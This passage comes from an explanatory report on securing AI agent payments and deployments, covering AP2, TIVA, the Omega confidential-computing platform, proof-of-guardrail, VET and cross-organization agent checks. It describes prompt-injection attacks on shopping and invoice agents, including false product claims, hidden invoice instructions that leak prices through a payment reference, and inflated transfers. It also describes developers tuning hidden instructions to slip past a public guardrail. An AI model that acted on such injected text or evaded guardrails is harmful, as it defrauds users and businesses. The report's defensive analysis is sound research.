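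Better models don't reliably solve the problem. The false claim succeeded between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time across 17 Google models, including expensive ones, and 41.1% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 accepted it in 1.2% of trials, often checking availability with the merchant or suggesting another option instead. Google's consumer assistant rejected the claim all eight times when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but accepted it in all 12 trials when it read the same sentence on a web page.

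The false claim is the most worrying attack for AP2 because the resulting cart contains a real product at its listed price. In the shoe example, a merchant could falsely write that an $85 pair has been discontinued and replaced by the $118 pair. The agent would buy the more expensive pair within the user's limits, and every signature would be valid.

Louck and colleagues also measured what signed limits would have caught by applying AP2's checks to the results of attacks on 27 models. A list of approved payees rejected all 634 payments redirected to an attacker. A ceiling at the displayed price of $349 rejected all 534 purchases in which the merchant had raised the charge to $401.35. But the ceiling let through all 597 carts with an unrequested extra, because the total hadn't changed. A tight ceiling blocked every switch to a more expensive product, but a looser one could let the switch through.

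These checks work only if someone fills in the limits. Google's sample agent for purchases made while the user is absent sets a payee list and an amount range. Its sample for purchases made while the user is present leaves the limits empty and relies on the user to notice any problems.

The researchers' own defence, A-VIP, compares the cart with a saved copy of the listing, which catches altered carts. It can't detect a false claim about an unaltered cart, so it asks the user to confirm whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest match. That rule flagged all 68 successful steering attacks the researchers checked. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a more expensive product in which the user gave no budget. It interrupted none of the eight that included a budget, because it treats a budget as permission. The user who asked for shoes under $120 would therefore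 probably get no warning when the agent moved from the $85 pair to the $118 one.

Aviv and colleagues looked beyond product pages and catalogued 48 threats. They rated eight as high risk and demonstrated all eight on a test system. In one demonstration, a fraudster with a stolen card number runs the shopping agent and edits an unprotected field to indicate that the cardholder has already passed an extra security check. The payment companies accept this claim and skip the check. Because the researchers built the system they attacked, the demonstrations show that such flaws are possible, but not how common they will be in real deployments.

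### TIVA: a contract that holds the money

In AP2, several companies check the limits, and the user has to trust each of them to do so. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) proposes TIVA, a system that moves the checks onto a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. A smart contract, which is a program those computers run, holds the user's money and pays it out only when the contract's conditions are met.

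The user might sign a mandate for up to three units of a product, at $100 each, from one vendor before a certain date. The contract verifies the signature and the conditions before it pays. The user can also set a standing allowance, such as ten digital dollars a day for cloud services. The contract keeps the running total itself, so a hijacked agent couldn't spend the same day's allowance twice.

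TIVA can also require the agent to run in a TEE. The contract would then reject any payment request without a valid attestation report. This would stop someone from substituting a modified agent and help protect the agent's key from the machine's operator. It wouldn't help with the false claim about the $85 shoes, because the approved agent would read the claim and send a genuine request from inside the TEE.

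Acharya concedes that an agent can still act badly within its limits, and relies on careful mandates to reduce that risk. The security analysis consists of arguments, without attack tests or measurements. The contract can't verify that the vendor shipped the right product, and blockchain payments are hard to reverse, so a buyer with a complaint may be better off with an ordinary credit card.

### Settling disputes and preventing bad purchases

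AP2 is most useful in a dispute about what the parties agreed. If a merchant charges $180 for a cart it signed at $118, the signed cart proves the agreed price. If a user falsely denies approving a purchase, the card network can examine the signed mandate. The denial is harder to believe if the signing key requires a fingerprint. If the agent's provider signed the mandate, it is only as reliable as the provider's records.

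For the user with the racing shoes, the same evidence helps the merchant, because the pair is within the signed limits. If the merchant lied about the cheaper shoes, it did so in the product description, which the mandates don't need to include. The user would need the agent's log or a saved copy of the page to prove it. The most useful field for the user may be the return policy, which is 30 days in the sample cart in AP2's documentation.

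AP2 provides evidence, but the payment networks decide who bears a loss. It also doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the records. Aviv and colleagues point out that privacy rules may require a company to delete them, and that a marketplace's signature can hide which seller set the price.

AP2's value for prevention is narrower. Its designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker and try to limit the damage. This works fairly well for the shoes, because if the credential provider refuses a second use, the worst result is one unwanted pair from an approved shop. It protects a company much less if its invoice agent may spend $5,000 at a time.

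When the user is away, the evidence also depends on the agent's key. If the agent runs on a rented server without hardware protection, the server's operator could copy the key and the open mandates from memory and sign a purchase within the user's limits. The records would look as if the agent had made the purchase.

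## Hiding an agent from its cloud operator: the Omega platform

Whoever controls a server's hypervisor can ordinarily read and rewrite the memory of the virtual machines on it. Encrypting data on disk and in transit doesn't prevent this, because an ordinary processor can only work on the agent's keys, emails and rules when they are unencrypted.

This attacker could copy the invoice agent's credentials and prompts. They could also defeat a policy engine on the same machine by leaving its $5,000 limit in place and changing its answer from "deny" to "allow", or by waiting for it to approve a payment to the paper supplier and replacing the account number before the call goes out. The software that mathematically checks Cedar rules wouldn't detect either change, because it examines the rules' text, not the memory of the machine enforcing them. Moving the engine to a separate gateway means trusting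 whoever controls the gateway's host instead.

An outside intruder can also gain a cloud operator's access. *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), by the US agencies CISA and NSA and their Canadian counterpart, describes a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against VMware's virtualization software. At one victim, the intruders used an outside IT contractor's credentials to reach the server that manages the virtual machines, and kept their access from April 2024 until at least September 2025. The agencies warn that such access lets attackers clone virtual machines and extract credentials from the copies. Google Cloud attributes these intrusions to weak security design and poor monitoring of the virtualization layer, not to a flaw in a vendor's product, so installing updates wouldn't have been enough to prevent them.

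Cryptographic methods make it possible to compute on data without decrypting it, but Forough and colleagues estimate that they require 100 to 10,000 times the computing resources of ordinary computation. Hardware protection adds much less overhead.

### Many agents in one protected machine

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a research platform for running agents on a server whose operator the user doesn't trust. Omega uses NVIDIA's H100 GPU together with the AMD encrypted virtual machines described earlier. A virtual machine with this kind of protection is called a confidential VM.

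Giving every agent its own confidential VM, the obvious design, slows startup and limits how many agents a server can run. Bodea and colleagues found that each VM took about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's hardware supports only about 500 per server. A confidential VM also doesn't isolate the programs inside it from each other by default, so a hijacked agent could reach a policy engine running in the same VM.

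Omega instead puts many agents in one confidential VM and separates them with privilege levels that the processor enforces:

- Level 0 holds a small monitor that controls which memory the other levels can reach and records measurements of the software as it starts.
- Level 1 holds the storage and GPU software, the policy engine, and an orchestrator that starts agents and passes on their messages.
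- Level 2 holds the agents and the language model, each in its own memory.

An agent at level 2 has no direct access to the network or the disk. To pay an invoice, for example, it has to ask the orchestrator, which runs the policy engine before forwarding the call. This design comes close to meeting the "always invoked" requirement for a reference monitor, but it does less well on the requirement that the monitor be small enough to test completely, because level 1 includes Linux.

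Omega's rules can restrict which tools an agent calls, what inputs it gives them and how many calls it makes, or require the user's approval. The agent's developer writes a rule template and the user fills in the values. For example, a finance department could allow one payment of up to $5,000 per task.

### Checking the processor and the GPU

The processor's encryption doesn't cover a separate GPU, where most of the language model's computation runs. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for proving how someone trained or ran a model, explains that a confidential VM shouldn't trust a GPU just because the host has attached it. The VM has to get a signed report from the GPU and check the GPU's firmware and security settings.

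Omega combines the two kinds of evidence:

1. AMD's secure processor measures the monitor. The monitor and firmware then measure each later piece of software, and start-up continues only if the results match reference values stored in the monitor.
2. Omega checks the GPU's report and opens an encrypted channel to it. The GPU rejects requests that arrive any other way.
3. The user sends a nonce. Omega creates a key pair and asks the secure processor for a report that includes the nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of the new public key.
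4. The user checks both reports and the software measurements, agrees a shared secret with Omega, and uses it to encrypt later requests.

If the host substitutes another GPU's report or its own public key, the hash no longer matches the one in AMD's signed report. The procedure assumes that nobody has extracted the chips' signing keys.

Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, which would be too slow to repeat for every task. Omega therefore stores these measurements and, for each task, adds only the user's input, policy and result, which takes about 0.2 seconds. The final report ties an answer to a particular model, agent, policy and request.

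Bodea and colleagues also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on message protocols. They used it to prove that when a user accepts the final report, the result came from a genuine Omega system and was computed for that user's request. The proof assumes that AMD's and NVIDIA's attestation works, and it covers the protocol's design, not the code that implements it.

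### Sending secrets only to verified code

The host supplies the image from which a virtual machine starts, so it could read a bank credential stored there. To prevent this, the machine can start without secrets and receive them only after it has shown what it is running. Omega's users send their prompts and data at that point. The orchestrator also validates each agent's image before launching it and forwards tool calls only if the policy allows them.

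*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to phones and other local devices, where the makers of the agent, the model and the apps don't trust one another. Each maker loads a public image into a separate confidential VM, which opens an encrypted connection to that maker and sends a signed report. The maker sends the model weights, prompts or private code only after receiving the report, so this first report covers the public image but not the private code that arrives later. The design added less than 5.15% to running time on a prototype board. Arm processors with the necessary feature weren't yet on sale.

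The finance department could keep the invoice agent's bank credential in a separate key service. The agent's VM would send the service a report containing its measurement and the hash of a fresh public key. If the measurement matched the approved version, the service would encrypt the credential so that only that VM could decrypt it. If an operator started a modified agent, or one with a $50,000 limit written into its image, the measurement would differ and the service would not release the credential.

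Someone has to approve a new measurement after every software update, and that person can approve a malicious version and obtain the credential through the normal process. The hardware stops the cloud operator from stealing the credential, but it doesn't stop the company's own release managers.

### Testing the rules without the walls

Bodea and colleagues tested Omega's rules against five kinds of attack adapted from the MCPSecBench benchmark. One injected an instruction to always buy guitars in pairs, and another injected an instruction to add 1,000 to any transfer. Without the rules, the attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time against GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, but none succeeded with the rules on.

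The researchers wrote each rule with the attack in mind, so the zeros are weak evidence about attacks that an administrator hasn't anticipated. The defence against inflated transfers also requires the user to confirm the payment, and it works only if the user notices the wrong amount. The result didn't depend on the hardware either, and a Cedar gateway could enforce several of the same limits. The hardware adds protection of the rules from the host's operator, but this test didn't include the operator as an attacker.

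The agent didn't always do the task correctly after an attack was blocked. It made the correct tool call for 99% of ordinary requests, 71.2% when the attacker's text was present, and 81% when the rules were also enabled. The policy engine's error message apparently sometimes helped it recover.

A more serious limitation is that the prototype didn't include the privilege levels, and Bodea and colleagues also evaluated it without the measured start-up. The system they tested therefore lacked the barrier meant to keep a hijacked agent away from the policy engine. From the measured time the processor takes to switch levels, they estimate that the barrier would add at most 0.03% to running time. That is a reasonable estimate of speed, but it isn't evidence that the barrier works.

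Omega started agents about 181 times faster than separate confidential VMs did and used roughly a tenth of the memory. On a set of website tasks, each step took 5% to 20% less time than with those VMs. Each step took 7% longer on average than with ordinary, unprotected VMs, and 36% longer than with unprotected containers, a lighter way to package software that many companies use. The paper's introduction says that Omega matches the performance of unprotected deployments, which is hard to reconcile with the 36% figure. These timings also exclude the time spent calculating measurements.

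Omega keeps a log of each agent's model calls, tool calls and policy decisions. It encrypts entries before they reach the cloud company's disks and attaches a counter that can only increase, which exposes any attempt to restore an older copy. The user gets the relevant entries with each result. Unlike the AEGIS log described earlier, this one is designed to withstand attacks by an administrator of the host machine. However, it can still record a harmful payment accurately without marking it as harmful.

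### Four classes of attacker

The survey by Forough and colleagues sorts attackers by how much of the system they control:

| Attacker | What confidential computing helps protect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| External attacker, who writes material the agent reads | data inside the protected area, from the host | malicious instructions and the unsafe plans that follow from them |
| Co-tenant, who runs other software on the same hardware | memory, from direct reading | leaks through timing and shared components |
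| Infrastructure operator, who controls the hypervisor | prompts, model, credentials and running code | service outages, restored old states, data that leaves the protected area |
| Compromised agent, working with honest ones | the identity of each agent's software and the origin of its messages | false statements from a genuine agent |

Confidential computing is mainly designed to protect against the infrastructure operator. Someone who sends the invoice agent a malicious email is an external attacker, and Forough and colleagues say the hardware doesn't stop the email's meaning from affecting the model.

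Bodea and colleagues' security analysis of Omega lists attestation as the answer to backdoored models and poisoned tools, but attestation catches a bad model only if it replaced a vetted one. A model poisoned before its developer computed the reference hash will still match that hash.

The survey rates seven research systems on nine security goals. Omega gets full marks on five: keeping inputs confidential, keeping the model confidential, and protecting running code, tool calls and messages between agents from tampering. It gets partial marks on the other four: protecting stored memory, tracing where results came from, rejecting stale evidence, and resisting side channels (indirect leaks, such as through the time an operation takes). No other system gets full marks on more than three goals, and none of the seven gets full marks on rejecting stale evidence or resisting side channels.

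These ratings seem somewhat generous to Omega. Bodea and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks from their threat model, so even partial credit for stopping them is surprising. The survey also describes the MCPSecBench test as showing how easily someone can impersonate a tool server when there is no attestation. But Bodea and colleagues left impersonation attacks out of the test, because they considered them already prevented by Omega's design, and tested the written rules instead.

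### A leak through a permitted tool

Suppose the invoice agent runs in Omega with every privilege level working. The finance department has verified the reports and released the bank credential. An approved supplier, a courier firm, sends an invoice with a hidden instruction to find what the company pays other couriers and put those prices in the payment reference.

The agent reads the prices from its own protected memory, as it would for any legitimate task. It then requests a payment of the correct amount to the courier's approved account, with the competitors' prices in the reference field. The policy engine checks the payee and the amount, and allows the call. Omega encrypts the request on its way to the bank, so the host's operator learns nothing about the prices. The bank then decrypts the request, and the attacker gets the prices it asked for from the courier's statement.

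As with EchoLeak, no measurement changes. A rule could stop this leak by accepting only the invoice number as a reference. An email tool is harder to restrict this way because its purpose is to send text that nobody has written in advance. CaMeL's records of where each value came from would be more useful there, and a company could run such a check inside a confidential VM.

Because the agent is hidden from the host, the cloud company's security staff can't inspect its memory for signs that it has been hijacked. Any monitoring of the agent's contents has to run inside the protected area or at the services the agent contacts.

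### The cost on current GPUs

Omega was tested on an H100, which is from an older generation than NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads with protection on and off on a server with eight Blackwell B200s and Intel processors. Both work at Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing vendor, but they report unfavourable results as well as good ones.

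| Workload | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| One GPU, patched software | under 1% |
| One GPU, standard version of the SGLang serving software | 34–39% |
| Large model on four GPUs | about 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| The same model on eight GPUs, short answers | about 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed. Most of the delay comes from communication, starting with the commands that the processor sends to the GPU. Each took 15.7 microseconds with protection on and 3.45 with it off. In a test of vLLM, another popular program for running models, generating the next token (a word or part of one) for a batch of requests took about 185 commands:

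185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

The same step took about 4.5 milliseconds without protection, so the server's output fell by a third. Having the processor send commands in batches removes most of this slowdown. SGLang slows down for a related reason, because protection makes the processor wait while each new token is copied back from the GPU. Moving that copying to a background task reduced the slowdown to below 1%, but the standard versions of these programs didn't yet include the change.

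GPUs that share a model also have to encrypt the data they exchange, which adds overhead that software can't remove. Most of this overhead occurs while the model reads its input. With inputs of about 1,000 tokens, the overhead fell from 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens to 1.1% for answers of 2,048 tokens.

This is awkward for agents, which often read long documents and then write a short tool call. Asad and Grunseid didn't test agents, but they tested inputs of about 32,000 tokens with 256-token answers. The overhead was 14.5% for one model and 1.9% for another, which was split across the GPUs in a way that needed less encrypted traffic. A company that wants the lower overhead may therefore have to consider encrypted traffic when deciding how to split its model.

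The benchmark doesn't include attestation or the time to start a confidential VM. Copying data from the processor to the GPU was about 15 times slower with protection on, which slows the start of a new server but matters little once the model is loaded. For a service that runs all day, a few percent of overhead is reasonable for keeping the host's operator out of customer records. It is harder to justify for agents that handle only public information.

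### What usually stays outside

Omega runs an open-weight model on its own protected GPU. Many companies instead use a commercial model over the internet, so their agents' prompts leave the confidential VM with every request. The model's provider can read those prompts unless it uses similar hardware and proves that it does.

The services behind the tools are usually outside the protected area as well. Forough and colleagues place document search, external storage and outside tools beyond it or only partly within it. The invoice agent's mail server, supplier database and bank would be outside, so the hardware protecting the agent wouldn't stop an intruder from editing the supplier records.

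The host can also observe the agent's traffic from outside. Encryption hides what the agent sends, but not necessarily when it contacts the bank, how often, or how much data it transfers. A burst of activity between two companies' agents could reveal a confidential deal.

Finally, the operator can still turn the machine off. Omega saves log entries in batches, so a shutdown before the next save could lose the record of a payment the bank has already made. After a restart, the agent might pay the same invoice again. The bank can prevent this with an ordinary software check that refuses a second payment with the same invoice number.

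## Proving to an outsider that a safety check ran: proof-of-guardrail

The bank can rely on its check for duplicate invoices because it runs the check itself. When people use somebody else's agent, the developer may advertise a guardrail that screens every answer, but users see only the answers and can't tell whether the guardrail ran.

In 2024, the FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law, and the Los Angeles district attorney accused NGL Labs of lying about such a filter. NGL sold an anonymous messaging app to teenagers and advertised "world class AI content moderation" against cyberbullying, but users reported that bullying and threats were rampant. NGL and two of its founders agreed to pay $5 million to settle this and other allegations. A lawsuit can punish a false claim only after the fact, so it doesn't help someone decide whether to trust the next answer.

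### What a developer's signature proves

Suppose a company rents its invoice agent from an outside developer, who promises that a guardrail checks everything the agent does. If the developer signed each answer together with the statement "this passed the guardrail", the signature would prove only that the developer made the statement, since they could sign it with the guardrail switched off.

Publishing the guardrail's source code doesn't prove that it ran either, since the developer may be running different code. An auditor could inspect the real system, but the developer could change it the next day. Developers also want to keep their agents' instructions secret, and Jin and colleagues point out that when agents work across many platforms, there may be no auditor everyone trusts.

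### Letting the TEE sign

Proof-of-guardrail, the system Jin and colleagues propose, has a TEE sign the evidence instead of the developer. It works as follows:

1. The developer puts the guardrail in a public wrapper program, *f*, which all the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs must pass through.
2. The TEE loads *f* and records its measurement, *m*.
3. *f* loads the developer's private agent as a secret input. This happens after the measurement, so *m* reveals nothing about the agent.
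4. The user sends an input, *x*. *f* runs the agent, applies the guardrail and produces a response, *r*.
5. *f* computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), and the TEE signs a report containing *m* and *d*.

The user checks the signature, then recomputes *m* and *d*. To get *m*, the user or someone they trust builds *f* from its public source code. To get *d*, the user hashes the question they sent and the answer they received. If the signature is valid and both values match, the answer came from a program that applies the guardrail before it requests a signature, and the developer has not had to reveal the agent.

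Jin and colleagues built their prototype for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and ran it in AWS's Nitro Enclaves. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* explains that Amazon's hypervisor attests to the program and Amazon's certificate authority backs the signature, so the signer isn't a processor made by an independent company. The prototype therefore protects users from a developer who rents a machine from Amazon, but they still have to trust Amazon. That is reasonable when the developer is the main worry, but it wouldn't suit someone who wanted protection from the cloud operator.

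The user also has to check the right measurement. The project's website lists PCR2 as the value to compare. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, PCR2 covers the applications, PCR1 covers the kernel and start-up files, and PCR0 covers the whole image. A developer could probably interfere with the guardrail by altering the kernel and leaving the applications unchanged. Comparing PCR0 as well would expose the change.

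The version for chat apps leaves the question, *x*, out of the hash, so the report covers only the response. A dishonest developer could ask the agent a harmless question, get the answer "Yes, that's safe", and give that answer and its signed report to a user who had asked about something dangerous. The general design prevents this by including the question in the hash.

In the chat version, the model sends its answer to the signing tool separately from the reply it shows the user, and the two can differ. In the paper's sample conversation about a risky investment, the visible reply begins "No. You should not put the entire $20,000", but the signed text begins "No. Do not put the whole". A user who hashed the visible reply would get a mismatch, so users have to read and rely on the signed text.

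### Tampering, delay and cost

Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed report in 100, and the agent's response in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time. These tests show that the prototype uses hashes and signatures correctly, but they provide little evidence about whether a developer could get around the guardrail without changing any of the three.

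The TEE made each step between 25% and 38% slower, mainly because of encryption and the extra software that carries network traffic in and out:

| Step | Without the TEE | With the TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a content filter | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Agent's response in the content test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Loki, a fact checker | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Agent's response in the fact-checking test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

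Producing a report took about 100 milliseconds and checking one took about 5. Neither delay matters much to someone waiting for a chatbot to reply, and the fact checker is slow with or without the TEE.

The machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary one that can run OpenClaw. Over a 30-day month, that is about $138 instead of $7.50. Most of the difference comes from memory, because a Nitro Enclave has to hold the whole guardrail environment in RAM, including a Linux kernel. $138 is a small expense for a business that handles invoices, but a hobbyist who runs a free bot might not want to pay it.

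### Unsafe answers with valid proofs

Jin and colleagues also measured how well the guardrails worked. On ToxicChat, a standard set of test conversations, Llama Guard 3 caught 54 of every 100 unsafe cases (a recall of 0.54). The other 46 would pass, each with a valid proof that the filter had examined it. About 41 of every 100 cases the filter flagged were false alarms.

A proof can still be useful if the developer is honest. Let *p* be the share of answers that would be unsafe without a filter. Llama Guard passed 46% of unsafe cases and 89% of safe ones, so among the answers that pass, the unsafe share is

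0.46*p* / (0.46*p* + 0.89(1 − *p*))

If *p* is 10%, the result is about 5.4%. Learning that the filter ran roughly halves the user's risk, assuming the filter does as well on the agent's answers as it did on the test.

Newer filters do better. On a different collection of tests, *RealGuard* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 caught 53.6% of harmful responses, while Qwen3Guard, a newer open model of the same size, caught 83% on its stricter setting and missed the other 17%. These figures depend heavily on the test. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), Llama Guard 3 scored 0.30 on ToxicChat by F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Jin and colleagues had found 0.56 on the same dataset. A developer can switch to a better filter, but the change produces a new measurement, which users then have to learn and accept.

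The fact checker, by contrast, caught 81% of false statements but cleared only 61% of true ones, so users who relied on it would lose a lot of correct information.

Proof-of-guardrail is much more convincing when the guardrail is a rule rather than a model. If the wrapper contained a rule that the invoice agent may pay only listed accounts and no more than $5,000 at a time, a valid proof would show that the developer had applied that rule. The 46% miss rate would not apply, although the rule could still be badly written. The wrapper would also need to include the payee and amount in the hash so that the bank could match the proof to the specific payment.

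### Developers who practise against a public filter

The guardrail has to be public so that users can compute the expected measurement. This means that a dishonest developer, unlike most attackers, can run the same filter on their own computer and try as many wordings as they like, unnoticed, before using one on a customer.

Jin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fictional company, ALICE, whose investment adviser is secretly instructed to praise ALICE's stock. In their demonstration, the public wrapper adds an instruction to give balanced information and runs a fact checker on the answers. But the developer's private instructions go to the same model, and the user can't read them. The developer could keep rewriting those instructions until the agent promoted the stock in terms the fact checker accepted, and every answer would still carry a valid proof. The agent might, for example,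 make only true statements and leave out the bad news.

The success of the adaptive attacks described earlier suggests that this would often work, especially since the developer writes the agent's instructions and doesn't have to hijack it from outside, as those attackers did.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge this risk and warn against advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. They recommend that users insist on guardrails the research community regards as best practice. This would stop a developer from choosing a filter that blocks almost nothing, but the developer could still practise getting past a good one. Keeping the guardrail secret would make that harder, but someone other than the user would then have to vouch for its measurement, and the design was meant to avoid relying on a trusted auditor.

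### Flaws in the program that the TEE measures

The proof also depends on the wrapper having no flaw that lets the agent escape it. The agent is loaded after the measurement, so the report doesn't describe it. If the agent could run arbitrary commands inside the TEE, it could switch off the guardrail. It could also send text directly to the program that requests signatures. That program accepts any data, so the agent could get a valid report for an answer the guardrail never examined.

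OpenClaw is particularly hard to contain because people use it to run commands. In *ClawGuard*, Jin describes the system as a research prototype, assumes the agent can't run arbitrary commands in the TEE, and lists stronger limits as future work. The paper's remedy is to accept only prompts, not executable code, from the developer. That would make the proof more reliable but exclude agents that need the developer's own software.

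Large companies make mistakes here too. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a review of a system that Meta built to summarise private messages without being able to read them. Before the launch, the auditors found 28 problems, eight of them serious. Several would have let an attacker defeat the protection while attestation continued to succeed:

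- The system read a settings file after the TEE had taken its measurement. Someone inside Meta could have added a setting that loaded malicious code, which could then have copied every message.
- The measurement left out the tables that describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. A malicious hypervisor could have invented a device with access to the protected memory.
- Reports contained no nonce or timestamp. An attacker who broke into one TEE and stole its connection keys could have reused its report indefinitely, on a fake server anywhere in the world.

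Meta fixed 16 of the problems fully and four partly, and explained why it left eight minor ones unfixed. The auditors concluded that TEEs can support private AI features if developers treat everything outside the measurement as hostile. For proof-of-guardrail, that includes the developer's agent. Someone also has to read the wrapper closely enough to find mistakes like these, because the hash can match even when the wrapper contains them.

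### When the model runs at another company

In the prototype, the agent's model and Llama Guard both ran outside the TEE. The wrapper called both over the internet, reaching Llama Guard through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many models. The proof therefore shows that the wrapper requested Llama Guard's verdict from OpenRouter and acted on the reply, but it can't show that Llama Guard produced that reply.

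Most agents depend on outside models in this way. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) study what the operator of such an agent can prove. They assume the outside services are honest and treat the operator as the attacker, who may replace the model, change its inputs or invent its outputs. They cite cases of developers impersonating their own supposedly autonomous agents for money.

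VET gives each agent an identity document that lists its model, its tools, and hashes of the code that writes requests and reads replies, and specifies how to verify each part. A verifier checks a proof for every request the agent made, then checks that the requests and replies form one consistent record. Grigor and colleagues prove that an attacker can't break the combined proof without breaking at least one of the separate proofs. An attacker who can forge one of those can forge part of the record.

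An ordinary log of an encrypted web connection can't prove that the model wrote the replies. Both ends share the keys that protect the messages, so the operator could have written the replies and encrypted them correctly. VET's main solution, a Web Proof, splits the operator's end of the connection between the operator and an independent notary. Neither can complete the connection alone, and only the operator can read the messages. The notary then signs a sealed record of the exchange. The operator can show a verifier the relevant parts and hide others, such as the password for the model's service.

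A faster method sends the traffic through a proxy in a TEE, which signs what passes through it. The proxy can read everything, so Grigor and colleagues recommend it mainly for public information. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a direct request took 1.80 seconds, the TEE proxy took 1.97, and a Web Proof took 2.46 for the first message of a conversation. By the 32nd message the Web Proof took 6.61 seconds, because each request includes the whole conversation. The paper says the slowdown is usually less than threefold, but four of the five models had exceeded that by the 32nd message. Summarising older messages would help, but this kind of compaction risks confusion over who wrote what.

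Proving the model's calculation itself without special hardware is far slower. Grigor and colleagues cite about 15 seconds per output for a network with 61,000 parameters, roughly a hundred-thousandth the size of the smaller language models they tested.

They also built a trading agent, VeriTrade, that publishes proofs with each trade. It gets market prices through a TEE proxy and uses Web Proofs for its requests to Claude, and each decision takes about 5.8 seconds. Anyone can check that Claude's service returned the decision to buy or sell. However, the operator could run the agent ten times and publish only the decision they liked. The operator could also reuse an old proof, since VET can't yet show that a proof is recent. And if the notary's signing key leaked, anyone who obtained it could sign conversations that never happened.

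### Which model answered?

VET's assumption that the outside service is honest matters most when that service is a reseller. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to sell access to well-known models. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 model offerings from three of the services. Eleven of the 24 failed a test that identifies models from their answers. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's own service for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84%, while the three resellers' versions scored about 37%.

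Such tests give probabilities, and a poor score can have causes other than a swapped model. The study also excluded companies that disclose how they route requests, including OpenRouter, so it isn't evidence against the service that Jin and colleagues used. But a Web Proof from a dishonest reseller would still be valid, because it would prove only that the reseller returned the text, not which model produced it.

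A reseller that substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests can be harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for this by counting the responses that the advertised model would be very unlikely to produce. The count can reveal a pattern across many responses, but it can't establish which model wrote any one of them, which is what a user checking a single payment needs to know.

A developer could fix this for the guardrail, at least, by including Llama Guard 3 in the measurement and running it inside a protected machine, as Omega does with its language model. This would be straightforward because Llama Guard 3 is fairly small and anyone can download it. An outside company could still run the agent's main model. The user would know which filter had checked the answer, though not which model had written it.

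### Checking an agent from another organization

Sometimes the evidence is for another company's software. Suppose the courier's billing agent asks the finance department's agent about an overdue invoice. A valid certificate would show that the request came from the courier, but not whether someone had changed the billing agent's instructions that morning.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) proposes a way to detect this. Each organization issues its own agents identity tokens, which can include the approved model, the approved tools and a hash of the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions). Every request carries a signed report of what the agent is running now, and the receiving organization compares the report with the token. If the courier's agent had a new prompt, the hashes would differ and the finance department's software would refuse the request.

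Nguyen and Husain simulated a group of universities whose agents exchange student records. They tested 14 attacks, each worded several ways, on five models and had a panel of other models judge the results. ATI's checks on identity, certificates, configuration and permissions raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%, and the agents completed ordinary tasks about as often as before. The checks took less than 0.2 milliseconds per request.

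The average hides a sharp division:

| Attack | Stopped with no checks | Stopped with all checks |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone changes its system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Someone replaces one of its tools | 79% | 100% |
| Someone resubmits an approved transaction | 15% | 75% |
| A document contains a prompt injection | 51% | 52% |

The configuration checks don't cover documents that the agent reads later. The 84% figure therefore depends on which attacks the researchers chose, and the researchers concentrated on the boundaries that ATI checks. For three of the 14 attacks, they also inferred some results instead of measuring them. On the 11 attacks they ran in full, the share stopped rose from 40% to 80%.

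The perfect scores for changed models, prompts and tools are also weaker evidence than they look. The whole simulation ran as one program on one computer, and its configuration check compared the agent that was about to answer with values the researchers recorded during setup. It didn't check a signed report from another organization. The software Nguyen and Husain released includes that feature, but their results don't come from it.

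Even in the released version, the report comes from the caller's own computer. An intruder who controlled the courier's server could run a malicious agent and report that it was the approved one. Nguyen and Husain say that ATI can't detect this. A dishonest courier wouldn't need to lie, because it decides which prompt to approve and the finance department sees only a hash. ATI is more useful when both organizations are honest and competent but one of their agents may have changed without permission.

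Proof-of-guardrail instead assumes that the party running the agent may be lying, so it needs a signer that this party can't control. Nguyen and Husain suggest adding such a signer to ATI by having a TPM or TEE produce the reports. An intruder on the courier's server could then no longer simply make up a report without a key that the hardware uses to sign.

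## Forged hardware reports: TEE.fail and the AMD root seed

Two teams of researchers have extracted the keys behind such reports from server processors. In October 2025, one team used physical access to an Intel machine and less than $1,000 of equipment. In May 2026, the other needed only software control of a server with an older AMD chip. Both teams could then sign a report with any contents, and a verifier following the normal attestation procedure would accept it.

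### Memory encryption that repeats

A TEE's processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips. On current Intel and AMD servers, the encrypted text (the ciphertext) depends on the data, a secret key and the memory address, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext.

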